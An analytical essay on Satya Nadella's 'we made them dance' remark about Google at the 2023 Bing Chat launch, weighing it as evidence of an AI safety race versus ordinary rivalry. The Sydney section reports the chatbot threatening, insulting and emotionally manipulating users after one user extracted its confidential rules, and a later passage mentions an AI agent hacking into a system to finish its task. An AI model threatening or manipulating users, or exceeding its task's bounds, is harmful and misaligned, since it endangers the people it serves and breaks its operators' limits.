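# Satya Nadella's "We Made Them Dance" Remark as Evidence of an AI Race

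## What Nadella said and the launch he was speaking about

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, used the phrase "we made them dance" about Google on 7 February 2023. That morning Microsoft had presented a new version of its search engine, Bing, with an AI chatbot, and Nadella was telling a journalist about taking on Google, which dominated search. Within days the chatbot was insulting and threatening some of its first users. Writers on AI risk have since quoted the phrase as a sign that AI companies were racing at the expense of care. Journalists still repeat it, as Windows Latest did in *Microsoft once said they will make Google dance* (2026). Nadella had by then put his challenge to Google down to "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023).

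### The exchange with The Verge

The journalist was Nilay Patel, editor-in-chief of the technology site The Verge, who met Nadella on Microsoft's campus in Redmond, Washington, a few hours after the presentation. The Verge published the conversation as a podcast and as an edited transcript, Patel's *Microsoft thinks AI can beat Google at search* (2023). About halfway through, Patel observed that Microsoft and Google had been at peace after years of open hostility, and had recently cooperated on Android devices and on Microsoft's office software for Chromebooks. He asked whether "head-on competition against their most important product" would change that relationship.

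Nadella began by saying that he had "the greatest of admirations for Google" and a lot of respect for its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and his team. He said he only wanted Microsoft to innovate. It had brought some more competition to search that day, and he had been waiting for this for 20 years. He then called Google "the 800-pound gorilla", an American idiom for a competitor too big to ignore, and said he hoped Microsoft's innovation would make it want to "come out and show that they can dance". His next sentence was "And I want people to know that we made them dance", and he added that this would be "a great day".

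Nadella hoped that Google would respond, and he wanted public credit for provoking it. He said "made" in the past tense, but he was describing a response that had not yet happened. Earlier in the interview he had used almost the same words, "what a great day it'll be", to describe a market in which several search engines shared the traffic more evenly and publishers, advertisers and users all gained. Neither Patel in his question nor Nadella in his answer mentioned safety, testing or the timing of the release.

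Most people have seen the remark in a shortened form. The Verge's pull quote joins the line about the gorilla to the line about dancing and omits everything in between. Three days later, Bove (2023), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete*, put the remark in a Fortune headline and included the gorilla line and the hope for a response further down. The full answer is friendlier than the headline, though it still includes the taunt.

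### Bing Chat and the search market

Bing Chat, as people came to call the chatbot, let users type questions in ordinary sentences. It searched the web, wrote an answer with links to its sources, and took follow-up questions. Its language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text to produce text, came from OpenAI, the San Francisco company that had released ChatGPT in November 2022. Microsoft adapted a newer model than ChatGPT's for search and named the result Prometheus. The companies later confirmed that the model was an early version of GPT-4. On stage, a Microsoft executive used the chatbot to plan a five-day family trip to Mexico City and work out whether a small sofa would fit into a particular car.

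The launch was a preview, which Microsoft opened on the day of the announcement (Microsoft, 2023). Most people could try only a limited number of queries and had to sign up for more, according to O'Brien's Associated Press report, *Microsoft CEO says it's important for AI to have 'human preferences'* (2023). Microsoft planned to extend the preview to millions of users in the following weeks.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and Bove put its total investment since that year at about $3 billion before a new $10 billion deal in January 2023. Bing had never come close to Google in search. Bove cited figures from the analytics firm Statcounter that gave Google around 93% of the market and Bing slightly over 3%. GeekWire (2023), a Seattle technology news site, reported on launch day that search and news advertising brought Microsoft about $12 billion a year, some 5% of its revenue,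 while Google's search business brought in more than $162 billion, over 57% of the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet. Google had announced a rival chatbot, Bard, the day before the launch.

These numbers explain why Nadella was cheerful about a problem Patel raised in the interview. An AI answer takes more computing than an old-style query, which ought to make each search less profitable. Nadella said Bing already made money with a tiny share, so each user it won would add to its gross margin, the revenue left after the direct costs of the service. He said "someone else", plainly Google, would have to "play to protect it all", meaning every user and all the margin.

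If three points of market share had moved from Google to Bing, Bing would have about doubled in size, and Google would have lost roughly 3% of its search revenue, or $5 billion a year. These figures give only the scale, because share of use does not convert neatly into revenue. If Google responded by adding a chatbot to all of its searches, it would also bear the extra computing cost on about thirty times Bing's volume. Nadella therefore had a financial reason to want Google to dance, because almost any response would cost Google more than the launch had cost Bing.

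### What Nadella said about safety

Safety had come up much earlier in the conversation. Patel asked how Microsoft could be sure that its principles for responsible AI carried over to a product built on an outside company's model. Nadella replied that OpenAI cared about safety, and that Microsoft had published its principles in 2016 and had been working them into its engineering since. He then listed the points where Microsoft could intervene, as part of what he called "everyday engineering practice": the quality and origin of the training text, human judgment in training, the instructions that accompany a user's question, filters that catch harmful or biased output at runtime, and a final safeguard in the finished product.

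That morning, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft AI Event LIVE Blog* (2023), Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible AI work, described a simulator that played a hostile user and conversed with the chatbot without human input. Linguists then helped classify the replies so that staff could test, analyse and improve the chatbot in quick cycles. Bird also said that the model still made mistakes and that there was more to do. O'Brien reported that Nadella told the launch audience that developers have to align AI with human preferences and social norms "out in the world", because "you're not going to do that in a lab".

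Nadella also talked about safety at some length on the day he made the remark. It is harder to say how much that matters. He and Bird named kinds of safeguard and a method of testing, but they gave no results, no standard the chatbot had to meet before release, and no indication of how long the testing had lasted.

### The "race starts today" quotation

Writers on AI risk often quote another remark Nadella made on 7 February, "the race starts today", which is easily confused with the "dance" remark. He said it on stage that morning, hours before his interview with Patel. Semafor (2023) put the audience at about 100 journalists and industry analysts.

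Reports from the room give slightly different versions of the line. Platformer's *Microsoft kickstarts the AI arms race* (2023) has "The race starts today", straight after a sentence about rapid innovation. GeekWire has the milder "A race starts today in terms of what you can expect". Goldman's same-day VentureBeat story, *The 'Race Starts Today' in Search as Microsoft Reveals New OpenAI-Powered Bing* (2023), adds "We're going to move fast". Windows Central's live blog also has those words, and Nadella then says he wants to have a lot of fun in search. The fullest version is in a post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI/Microsoft announce "next generation language model" integrated into Bing/Edge* (2023): "The race starts today, and we're going to move and move fast". Its writer already thought Microsoft's attitude was "kind of bad", because it seemed aimed at racing with Google.

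By the summer, research papers were quoting the remark, sometimes secondhand. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a paper about experts who signed that year's open letter for a pause in AI development, takes it from a TIME article. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) opens a discussion of corporate racing with it and adds that the chatbot was found "only weeks later" to have threatened users, though the gap was closer to one week.

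Nadella's remark to Patel expressed a wish to provoke a rival but did not mention how fast Microsoft would go. The better evidence that he committed the company to moving fast is the "race starts today" quotation from the stage, though the race he meant was for search. He described it the same way to CBS that week, in an interview that Bove quotes, as "a new race in the most important software category".

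### Sydney

Everything that made Bing Chat notorious became public after the remark. Willison (2023) noted in *Bing*, a blog post of 15 February, that people on the waiting list had started to get access only that week. None of Bing Chat's threats had been published when Nadella spoke to Patel, so a writer who presents the remark as dismissing them has the order of events wrong.

The public came to know the misbehaving chatbot as Sydney, the code name developers had used for the project (Fortune, 2023). Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student from Germany, was one of the first people to run into trouble with it. He got the chatbot to print what appeared to be its confidential rules and posted them on Twitter. Five days later, he asked what it knew about him. It listed personal details it had found online and called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality", according to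 TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users* (2023). *AI #1* (2023), an early round-up of such exchanges, records another line von Hagen received: "My rules are more important than not harming you".

Matt O'Brien, the Associated Press reporter who had covered the launch, told NPR that the chatbot complained about past news coverage of its errors, called him short, ugly and overweight, and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin (WHYY, *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'*, 2023).

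The best-known conversation took place on the night of 14 February. Roose (2023), in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, a New York Times column, describes a two-hour chat in which the program wrote that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that "You're married, but you don't love your spouse". Roose admitted that he had pushed it, including by asking it to speak as its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people hide. That weakens the column as evidence of what an ordinary user would have seen. Von Hagen's question was much plainer, though he had already published the rules by then.

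Microsoft first explained Bing's behaviour on 15 February, in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* (2023). It said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". Microsoft thought that long chats confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to copy the user's tone. Two days later, the company limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one reply. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* (2023) justified the limits with usage data showing that most people found their answer within five turns and only about 1% of conversations ran to 50 messages or more. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* (2023) reported that the company soon raised the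 limits to six turns per session and 60 chats per day.

### Race dynamics

Whether the remark is evidence of an AI race depends on what counts as a race. In some sense, rivals race whenever they want the same customers. AI safety researchers worry about something narrower, which they call race dynamics. Rivals who each want to be first take less care because care takes time, and this pushes the others to do the same.

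1. The rivals value being first.
2. Care, such as testing a system and fixing what the tests find, costs time.
3. A firm therefore cuts care in order to get ahead.
4. Its rival, afraid of falling behind, does the same.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* covers most of this, describing companies that would rather be first to market than safest and more careful firms that follow them under competitive pressure. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) is more explicit about the last step, saying that once one company has reduced its investment in safety, others "face pressure to match" the reduction.

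A company that badly wants to be first may get there by starting earlier or hiring more people, without cutting its testing. If it does cut corners, its rival may not follow. An executive's words can show that a company wants to beat its rival, but finding out whether it dropped a test, or whether the rival then dropped one in response, requires looking at what both companies did and why.

People disagreed about whether more care with Bing Chat would have meant a later release. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told NPR that a company which tries to anticipate every kind of interaction may take so long that "you're going to be undercut by the competition". Yusuf Mehdi, the Microsoft executive who had demonstrated Bing Chat on stage, replied in the same report that lab testing can find only so many problems, and that there were a handful of bad conversations among a million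 testers. If Mehdi was right, a delay would have done little to make the product safer. But Microsoft said the trouble appeared in chats of 15 questions or more, and a tester can hold a chat that long in an afternoon. Narayanan thought it "very clear" that Microsoft had not released the product responsibly.

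## The view that the remark shows companies racing at the expense of safety

Writers who find the remark alarming draw three conclusions from it, often without separating them. The first is that the people in charge of AI companies do not take the dangers of AI seriously. The second is that Microsoft released Bing Chat before it was ready because it wanted to beat Google. The third and broadest is that competition makes AI companies in general less careful. These conclusions need different evidence. An executive can be flippant about risk and still run a company that tests its products well, and one rushed launch does not prove that a whole industry is rushing.

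### Attitude

The best-known use of the remark is in an essay Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for TIME on 29 March 2023, seven weeks after the launch. Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, had been warning about superhuman AI for about 20 years. He was responding to that month's open letter, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He had declined to sign it because he thought it asked for too little.

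Yudkowsky expects that if anyone builds an AI much smarter than people under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth will die. He thinks preventing this would take precision, preparation and new scientific insights, and that the work could easily take 30 years or more. A failed first attempt would leave nobody alive to learn from it and try again. He argues that the head of Microsoft would not publicly gloat about goading a competitor if the world understood this. "This is not how the CEO of Microsoft talks in a sane world", he writes. He takes the remark to show an "overwhelming gap" between how seriously "we" treat the problem and how seriously we needed to treat it 30 years ago.

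Yudkowsky says "we" and offers Nadella as an example of a whole civilisation's attitude. He does not accuse Microsoft of any particular lapse, and he never mentions Sydney, although its threats had been public for about six weeks. His argument would be just as strong if Bing Chat had behaved perfectly, and it would still hold if Microsoft had tested the chatbot for years. It therefore cannot show whether Microsoft rushed the launch.

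This view depends mostly on the premise about superhuman AI. Nadella was talking about search, and nothing in his remark would change a reader's mind about that premise. Someone who sees Bing Chat as a step towards a machine that could kill everyone will find his cheerfulness shocking, while someone who sees it as a search engine with a chatbot attached will take the remark as banter.

In Yudkowsky's favour, the extreme risk was already known. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, whose model Microsoft was using, had told a gathering of venture capitalists in January that the worst case for AI was "lights-out for all of us", as Fortune (2023) reported in the week of the launch. The same article shows that Nadella had given the danger some thought. He told CBS that if AI became a threat, it would be because people let it. He wanted companies to begin with uses that people already understand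 well and in which they can take over if something goes wrong. The remark itself gives no sign of this position on safety. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that people cannot take over from a system that is much smarter than they are.

Inferring a chief executive's beliefs from his public statements is also risky. Holmes, in *Microsoft CEO Says AI 'Vicious Cycle' Will Boost Google*, contrasted Nadella's upbeat talk of February 2023 with his later testimony to a federal judge in Washington, where he gloomily described how AI could make Google even more powerful. Holmes observed that chief executives often "speak from both sides of their mouth", depending on the audience. More recently, Nadella has criticised OpenAI and Anthropic, against which Microsoft now positions itself. He objects that they cannot announce the end of white-collar work and still expect all the power they want for data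 centres, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft's Nadella turns on the AI giants he helped build* (2026). Each time, Nadella's words suited Microsoft's interests. The remark is therefore much better evidence of how he was willing to sound in public than of what he thought about risk.

The remark supports one step in the argument about race dynamics, that rivals value being first, since Nadella wanted people to know that Microsoft had moved and Google had to follow. It contains nothing about care taking extra time or about either company cutting back on it. Yudkowsky's point does not depend on those steps. He argues that anyone who took the danger seriously would have a strong reason not to want a race, and that Nadella sounded as if he had no such reason.

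### Cause

Gwern Branwen, a writer who follows AI research closely, posted a long comment on LessWrong in February 2023, while the Sydney transcripts were still coming out. He tried to explain why Bing Chat behaved so differently from ChatGPT. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the comment in his newsletter, *AI #1*, and put "the bulk of the probability" on Branwen's explanation.

Branwen describes Nadella as "all-in", talking of a race and of destroying Google's high profit margins in search advertising. He also describes a "hard deadline" to release the chatbot before Google announced its own. ChatGPT had been available for barely two and a half months, and its success had surprised even OpenAI, so Branwen thinks Microsoft could not have been planning its response for long. He concedes in a footnote that Nadella had seen Prometheus the previous summer, which might extend the timetable to six months,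 but he reads the early work as a normal project that became a "deathmarch" once ChatGPT succeeded.

Engineers with such a deadline would avoid anything technically risky. Branwen guessed that they had skipped reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a difficult stage of training that rewards a model for answers people rate highly. He also thought the pressure from above must be intense, because Microsoft had not shut the chatbot down after so many public errors.

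This comes much closer to describing race dynamics than Yudkowsky's essay does. Nadella wants to beat Google, proper training takes time, and Microsoft skips some of it. But neither Branwen nor Mowshowitz quotes the remark. Branwen relies on Nadella's race talk in general, and Mowshowitz quotes a different line, in which Nadella says he is "most excited about starting a new race".

Branwen's argument depends mostly on the deadline, which Nadella did not state. Branwen puts it in quotation marks, but the wording is plainly his own summary, since it has Microsoft hoping to "better pwn" Google (gamers' slang for humiliating an opponent). If the deadline existed in that form, Microsoft missed it by a day, because Google had already announced Bard.

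Mowshowitz first introduces the comment cautiously, writing that Branwen "explains, or at least speculates". Much later in the same newsletter, he states the hypothesis as fact, without adding any evidence, when he writes that Nadella "told his engineers to start running, gave them an impossible deadline". Quoting Nadella's remark would not have supplied that evidence, because an executive can boast about making a competitor dance whether his engineers had two months or two years.

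Mowshowitz is more convincing when he argues from the product itself. He partly accepts that no team of hired testers can match what the whole internet will try, but he insists that Microsoft could have done far better at red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The faults were bad enough, and easy enough to find, to make that plausible. Showing that competition caused the poor testing requires more evidence, such as the Wall Street Journal's later report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing. The remark shows that Nadella cared about beating Google, which helps establish a motive, but the rest of the argument depends on evidence about schedules and tests.

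### Pattern

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, use Nadella as an example in a general account of corporate behaviour. They treat an AI race as a structural risk, one that arises from the situation companies are in and does not require anyone to intend harm. Straight after the "race starts today" quotation, they cite an internal email in which Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about problems the company could fix later.

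That email is better evidence than anything Nadella said on 7 February, because Schillace was writing to colleagues and not to the public. He wrote as if Microsoft had no time for certain problems. This supports the claim that care takes time, and it suggests a willingness to cut back on it. The quotation does not show which problems he meant or whether anyone working on Bing Chat followed his advice.

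Hendrycks and colleagues also give examples from older industries. Ford was losing sales to imported cars in the 1960s and planned to design and build the Pinto in only 25 months. It delivered the car ahead of schedule, with a petrol tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing, hurrying to compete with Airbus, introduced a new flight-control system with inadequate testing and pilot training, and two crashes killed 346 people. In Bhopal, India, a gas leak killed thousands in 1984 after the company running the plant had cut spending on maintenance and training as its profits fell.

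Ford and Boeing fit the idea of a company that takes less care to save time and get ahead. Bhopal fits less well because the company was short of money rather than time. Hendrycks and colleagues don't describe a competitor becoming less careful in response in any of the three cases. Instead, they argue from theory that competition is likely to make even careful developers less careful.

*Why They're Worried*, a paper Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec wrote for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collects opinions on this last step. They sent 143 emails, mostly to early signatories of the pause letter, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. They set the "race starts today" quotation beside the "Code Red" that a Google manager had declared and Google's new fast-track review for speeding up releases. Phillip Isola, who studies machine learning at MIT,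 told them that "this is all happening because of competition". Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought a pause unlikely, partly because no company trusts the others to stop as well. These are informed opinions, but Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that they come only from people who had signed the pause letter.

Neither paper quotes the remark, and searches of the main preprint server for AI research turn up no other paper that does. This makes sense, since the remark does not mention speed. Yudkowsky's essay and journalists made the remark famous. Anyone who calls it a standard citation in research on AI races has probably confused the two quotations.

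The general claim can now be supported without Nadella's remark. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can change their minds. The 272 experts answered questions in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk, and each rated the severity only of risks in their own field. Assuming that companies and governments carried on as they were, the experts rated competitive dynamics 3.49 out of 5 for severity over the next five years, level at the top with dangerous AI capabilities and with cyberattacks and weapons. They gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or losses of over $100 billion. The estimate fell to 7% if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions.

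These figures are not fully independent of the theory, because the description of competitive dynamics that the experts received already stated that racing makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems. Their scores therefore measure how much harm they expect from racing, not whether racing makes companies careless. In written comments, one expert expected companies to release models even when they understood internally that serious harm was probable, and compared them to car and chemical manufacturers. Another thought that developers could reduce the competitive pressure fairly easily, for example by forming a mutual insurance company and policing each other through it.

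Saeri and colleagues see a collective-action problem. A developer that slows down for safety bears the competitive disadvantage alone, while the benefit goes to society at large. If they are right, companies have a reason to race regardless of what their chief executives say in interviews.

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) uses public documents and news reports to compare Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Frimpong defines "ethics suppression" as a company keeping its ethics reviewers while they lose the power to change or delay a release. Frimpong concluded that competition created this risk at all four companies, but found conflict over governance "less visible" at Microsoft than at Google or OpenAI. This finding weakens the case for making Microsoft the prime example, but it does little to clear the company, because outsiders might not see such a conflict. The study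 also cannot show that competition was to blame, because it included only companies that faced both strong competition and public controversy.

### Recent books

Venkat Ramaswamy and Krishnan Narayanan quote the remark without alarm in their recent business book, *The Co-Intelligence Revolution*. They present Bing's chatbot as a success and infer that the innovation worked. In their account, Microsoft took on a market that Google completely dominated, people held over 5 billion chats within a year, and Google had to respond with its own chatbot, Gemini. They end the story with Nadella's line, but he said it on launch day, before those chats had taken place and when Google's chatbot was still called Bard.

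Another book about the AI business does present a race as a concern, but it dates the start to the release of ChatGPT rather than to Nadella's remark. According to the summary in Next Big Idea Club's *Microsoft, Google, and Beyond*, the release was "like a starter's pistol", after which everyone was in "a mad dash to cash in on AI". Yudkowsky's use of the remark does not seem to have become the usual one, though two books are a very small sample.

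### Starting a race

A critic could fairly object that Microsoft was nothing like the companies in all these accounts of competition, which would like to be careful but feel that competition prevents it. Nadella was talking about putting pressure on another company. Microsoft had little to lose in search, and he sounded as if he was enjoying himself.

If companies take less care because they are afraid of falling behind, some other company has given them cause for that fear. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, described this pressure in a 2023 television interview quoted in *Video Link*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He said that a "starting gun" had gone off and that other companies now believed they had to release products too or "lose the race to Microsoft". He thought they could not do it that quickly and also get it right.

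Mowshowitz argued that the more groups race to build AI, the less likely they are to solve its safety problems, so anyone "encouraging or participating in such a race" should consider stopping. He was harshest on Elon Musk, who in his view had created OpenAI to race against Google. By that standard, Nadella incriminated himself when he asked for credit for making Google respond, even if his engineers had not skipped any tests.

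This is the best case for treating the remark as evidence of race dynamics, because it relies on what Nadella actually said. A company can start a race without being careless itself, if it makes a rival think that being careful will leave it too far behind. Nadella was pleased at the thought of forcing Google to react, but the remark does not show that he wanted or expected a careless reaction. Google could have responded with a thoroughly tested product. It is also doubtful that Nadella started the race if it began with ChatGPT more than two months earlier, and he may only have been glad to join and intensify it.

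Microsoft has since come under competitive pressure itself. Kahn (2026), writing in Fortune, describes a team of its engineers arriving early one January morning to work on an AI assistant, knowing that other companies were building similar products: "They are in a race. And they are behind." A company that helps start a race can easily fall behind in it, though a team that is behind has not necessarily compromised on safety.

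## The view that the remark shows ordinary business rivalry

When Nadella made the remark, Microsoft was far behind Google in search, and a company in that position has good reason to taunt the leader. The taunt gets people to compare the two products, and the leader looks worried if it replies and slow if it doesn't. Pepsi spent years inviting people to compare it with Coca-Cola in blind taste tests. In 2004 Apple hung banners at its developers' conference that read "Redmond, start your photocopiers", a jibe at Microsoft. People didn't take either campaign as evidence that the company was neglecting safety. On this view, Nadella was also just taunting a larger rival, and his words sound sinister only to people who already think AI is dangerous.

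### The case for competition

The rest of the interview fits this reading well. Nadella told Patel twice that more competition in search would help publishers, advertisers and users, the second time in answer to a question about copyright. He also said he did not start from "zero sum" and thought first about how the whole market could grow. His complaint about Google was commercial. He said Google made more money on Windows, Microsoft's own operating system, than all of Microsoft did.

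Competition can also make companies more careful, since a company whose chatbot insults users can lose them to a competitor. Technology executives used a version of this argument in September 2026, during an industry debate over whether to slow AI development. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that AI companies face "significant liability" for harm and so already have an incentive to build safely (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, Associated Press). Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia thought market forces made new laws unnecessary.

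Bing Chat offers some evidence that market pressure corrects faults, since Microsoft shortened conversations within days of the bad publicity. But Microsoft acted only after users had found the faults in the released product. That is tolerable when a chatbot calls a reporter ugly, but much less so when a product's first serious failure could kill people. Market pressure also works badly when customers cannot see the danger, as buyers of the Ford Pinto could not. Ford's rivalry with foreign carmakers was ordinary too, so Microsoft's rivalry with Google could be ordinary and still cause harm.

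The remark was also a little less ordinary than this view suggests. The Verge wrote in a newsletter that week that it was "rare" for the head of a big technology company to take such a public shot at a competitor. The writer had a reason to play up the drama, since the newsletter was promoting a colleague's interview, but still described the remark as a bold move against a rival with shrinking margins and said it was winning Nadella fans.

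### The antitrust testimony

Nadella explained the remark on 2 October 2023, when he testified in Washington in the US government's antitrust case against Google. Much of the case concerned Google's payments to be the default search engine on other companies' products, above all Apple's. Adam Severt, a Justice Department lawyer, asked Nadella how AI would change the search market and brought up the line about making Google dance. "Call it the exuberance of someone who has 3 percent share," Nadella replied, according to *Satya Nadella tells a court that Bing is worse than Google* (Pierce, 2023). Thurrott's *Satya Nadella Testifies in U.S. v. Google* gives a longer version of the answer, in which Nadella adds "that maybe I'll have 3.5 percent share".

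Severt, the government's lawyer, raised the boast, probably to give Nadella a chance to address it before Google's lawyers could use it. Nadella's testimony helped the government, but if a chatbot could loosen Google's hold on search, Google could argue that its dominance was fragile and that no court needed to end it.

Gaining the half a percentage point of market share that Nadella mentioned would have made Bing about a sixth bigger. Microsoft was earning $12 billion a year from search and news advertising at the time of the launch, so if revenue had grown in proportion, the gain would have been worth around $2 billion a year. A chief executive could reasonably get excited about that without thinking about who would build the most powerful AI.

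Nadella then warned that AI could make Google stronger. A search engine depends on websites letting it read their pages. Publishers were growing wary of AI companies that trained models on their work, and Nadella expected some publishers to sell access to their pages to Google alone. GeekWire reported that he worried Google would pay for these deals with its search profits. According to The Information's account of his testimony, Google could also offer publishers higher placement in its results, which is worth far more than higher placement on Bing.

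Bing would then have less material to search, which would make its results worse and drive away users. Nadella said Microsoft was already in a "vicious cycle" because a search engine with few users collects little data and so improves slowly. AI could make this cycle worse. He told the court that publishers with a Google deal were already asking Microsoft to match the terms.

### Bing's market share

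Eight months after its launch, the chatbot had done little to raise Bing's market share. In court, Nadella put the share at 3%, about the same as the figure Bove had cited in February. The headline of *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella takes the stand against Google* (Naishadham, 2023) says that even ChatGPT had not helped, and Thurrott took the testimony as an admission of what Microsoft had disputed when the Wall Street Journal reported it earlier. That reads slightly too much into Nadella's answer, because he was describing how modest his hopes had been, not reporting a measurement.

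Bing's share also varied widely by device. Nadella put it in the teens on Windows, where Microsoft makes Bing the default, and in the "low, low single digits" on phones. He thought people rarely change a default, which would explain why a much-publicised chatbot led so few of them to switch. Google's lead lawyer, John Schmidtlein, blamed Microsoft instead, and questioned Nadella about some two decades of the company's failures in search and mobile products.

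The flat share complicates the success story Ramaswamy and Narayanan tell in their business book. Many of the chats they count may have come from existing Bing users and from people who tried the chatbot but kept using Google. The launch drew many chats, but it had barely begun to win the users Nadella wanted. According to Kahn, Microsoft's later consumer chatbot, Copilot, was also far behind ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude by May 2026.

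In any case, commercial success is poor evidence about safety. A rushed product can sell well, and a carefully tested one can fail.

### Why neither statement is neutral

Oreskovic (2023), in *Satya Nadella wanted to make Google dance*, drew the same contrast as Holmes, between the "triumphantly crowing" Nadella of February and the witness of October. Nadella had something to gain both times, so the fact that he testified under oath is not enough reason to treat the testimony as the truth and the boast as bluster.

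In February, Nadella was launching a product and wanted attention for it. In October, the government was asking for a ruling that would in effect cancel Google's deal with Apple, and The Information pointed out that this would give Microsoft an opening to win the deal. Nadella testified that he was prepared to lose up to $15 billion a year to get it. The more helpless Bing looked, the stronger the case for such a ruling. He was under oath, which discourages a witness from lying about facts, but no one could check how exuberant he had felt in February.

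The two statements also conflict less than they appear to in the headlines. Nadella had told Patel in February that Bing had "very little share" and that he just wanted "a few users" more each day. Both times he sounded like the head of a small competitor trying to take business from a big one, which favours reading the remark as ordinary business rivalry. However, the trial was about defaults and market power, so the lawyers had little reason to ask how Microsoft had tested Bing Chat or chosen its release date.

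### Nadella's position in 2026

By 2026, Nadella was talking about competition in AI quite differently. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that AI capabilities should grow more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Nadella responded on X on 13 September. He wrote that AI was "not worth pursuing" unless it helped humanity and stayed under human control, according to Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity*. He welcomed "deliberate pacing" and the idea of placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, but insisted that a handful of organisations must not control the process. He also said Microsoft would publish a code of conduct for its own models and consult the public on it.

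This put him closer to Amodei than to Zuckerberg or Huang. But two days later, he defended competition again. When the hosts of the All-In podcast asked whether AI companies really needed to slow down, he said the technology had to reach everyone, which required a competitive market, according to *微软CEO纳德拉* (Lin, 2026), a Chinese report with a transcript. He also said that no amount of testing was too much. He compared an AI agent that hacks into a system to finish its task with a database that loses customers' data, saying the company has to stop and fix the bug. This resembles the "everyday engineering practice" he had described to Patel in 2023. He did not treat competition and care as being at odds in either interview.

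*Satya Nadella's two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Nadella told another podcast, 20VC, that he had been wrong to think making models bigger would also bring alignment, meaning that they act as people intend. In an essay on 6 December, Nadella called the argument over pacing "the right debate to have". He said he was glad of the White House's AI accord, although Microsoft was not among the six companies that signed it in September.

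Nadella's interview with Semafor on 21 October came closest to reversing the remark. Neely (2026), in *The case for coming second (Semafor)*, summarises it under the line "Satya Nadella has stopped trying to make anyone dance". Nadella reportedly called the leading AI labs "magical businesses" but said early success meant little in their industry. He wanted Microsoft to build a sturdy "dance floor" rather than compete with the labs on their terms. This means selling the software and computing that other companies need to use AI, whichever lab's model they choose. Microsoft still trains its own models, so it has not left the contest altogether.

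This position suits Microsoft as well as the earlier one did. In 2023 it had exclusive access to OpenAI's models and stood to gain from a fast-moving market. By June 2026 it lacked a competitive leading model and was trying to help turn models into cheap, interchangeable goods, according to *Microsoft's Satya Nadella: We Can't Let AI Giants Eat the Economy*. A slower pace at the leading labs would give Microsoft time to catch up. Neely similarly says that Nadella's doubts that the labs will keep their lead match his interests, though this doesn't make the doubts wrong.

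The comment to 20VC is the most useful of these statements for understanding 2023. If Nadella already believed then that bigger models would become better behaved, he may have seen little conflict between moving fast and being safe. His cheerfulness would then reflect a mistaken theory rather than indifference. But the comment does not show when he formed this belief, and he could have held it and still approved a rushed launch. His support for pacing is even less useful, because he gave it after more than three years of new evidence about what AI systems can do. His later views also cannot show whether engineers skipped a test in January 2023.

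### How much the remark should count

A calculation with invented numbers shows how weak the remark is as evidence about safety work. Suppose a chief executive in Nadella's position would make such a boast 60% of the time if competition had cut into safety work, and 50% of the time if it had not. Suppose also that someone thinks the two possibilities are equally likely before hearing the remark.

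Suppose there were 200 launches like Bing Chat's, half of them by companies that cut safety work. Those companies would produce 60 boasts and the others would produce 50, so about 55% of the boasts would come from companies that cut safety work. Hearing the remark should therefore raise this person's estimate of the chance that Microsoft cut safety work from 50% to about 55%.

The change is small because a careful challenger has almost as much reason to boast as a careless one. There is still some change because an executive who badly wants to win is probably a little more likely both to boast and to hurry the engineers. Silence would also have been weak evidence, since 40 of the 90 quiet launches, or 44%, would involve cuts to safety work.

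The answer depends on the ratio between the two percentages. If such boasts are as rare as The Verge thought, the figures might be 6% and 5%, and the answer would still be 55%. The remark would be stronger evidence if boasting were rare mainly among careful companies. With 6% for companies that cut safety work and 2% for those that did not, the answer would be 75%. Yudkowsky thinks nobody who understood the danger of superhuman AI would talk that way, which suggests a wide gap of this kind. But applying his point to Bing Chat would also require showing that executives who ignore that danger tend to test ordinary products badly.

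How far the remark shifts an estimate also depends on where the estimate started. Someone who already thought it 80% likely that competition had cut into safety work would move only to about 83%. The "race starts today" quotation is not a second, separate piece of evidence of the same strength, because Nadella said both things at the same launch and probably in the same mood.

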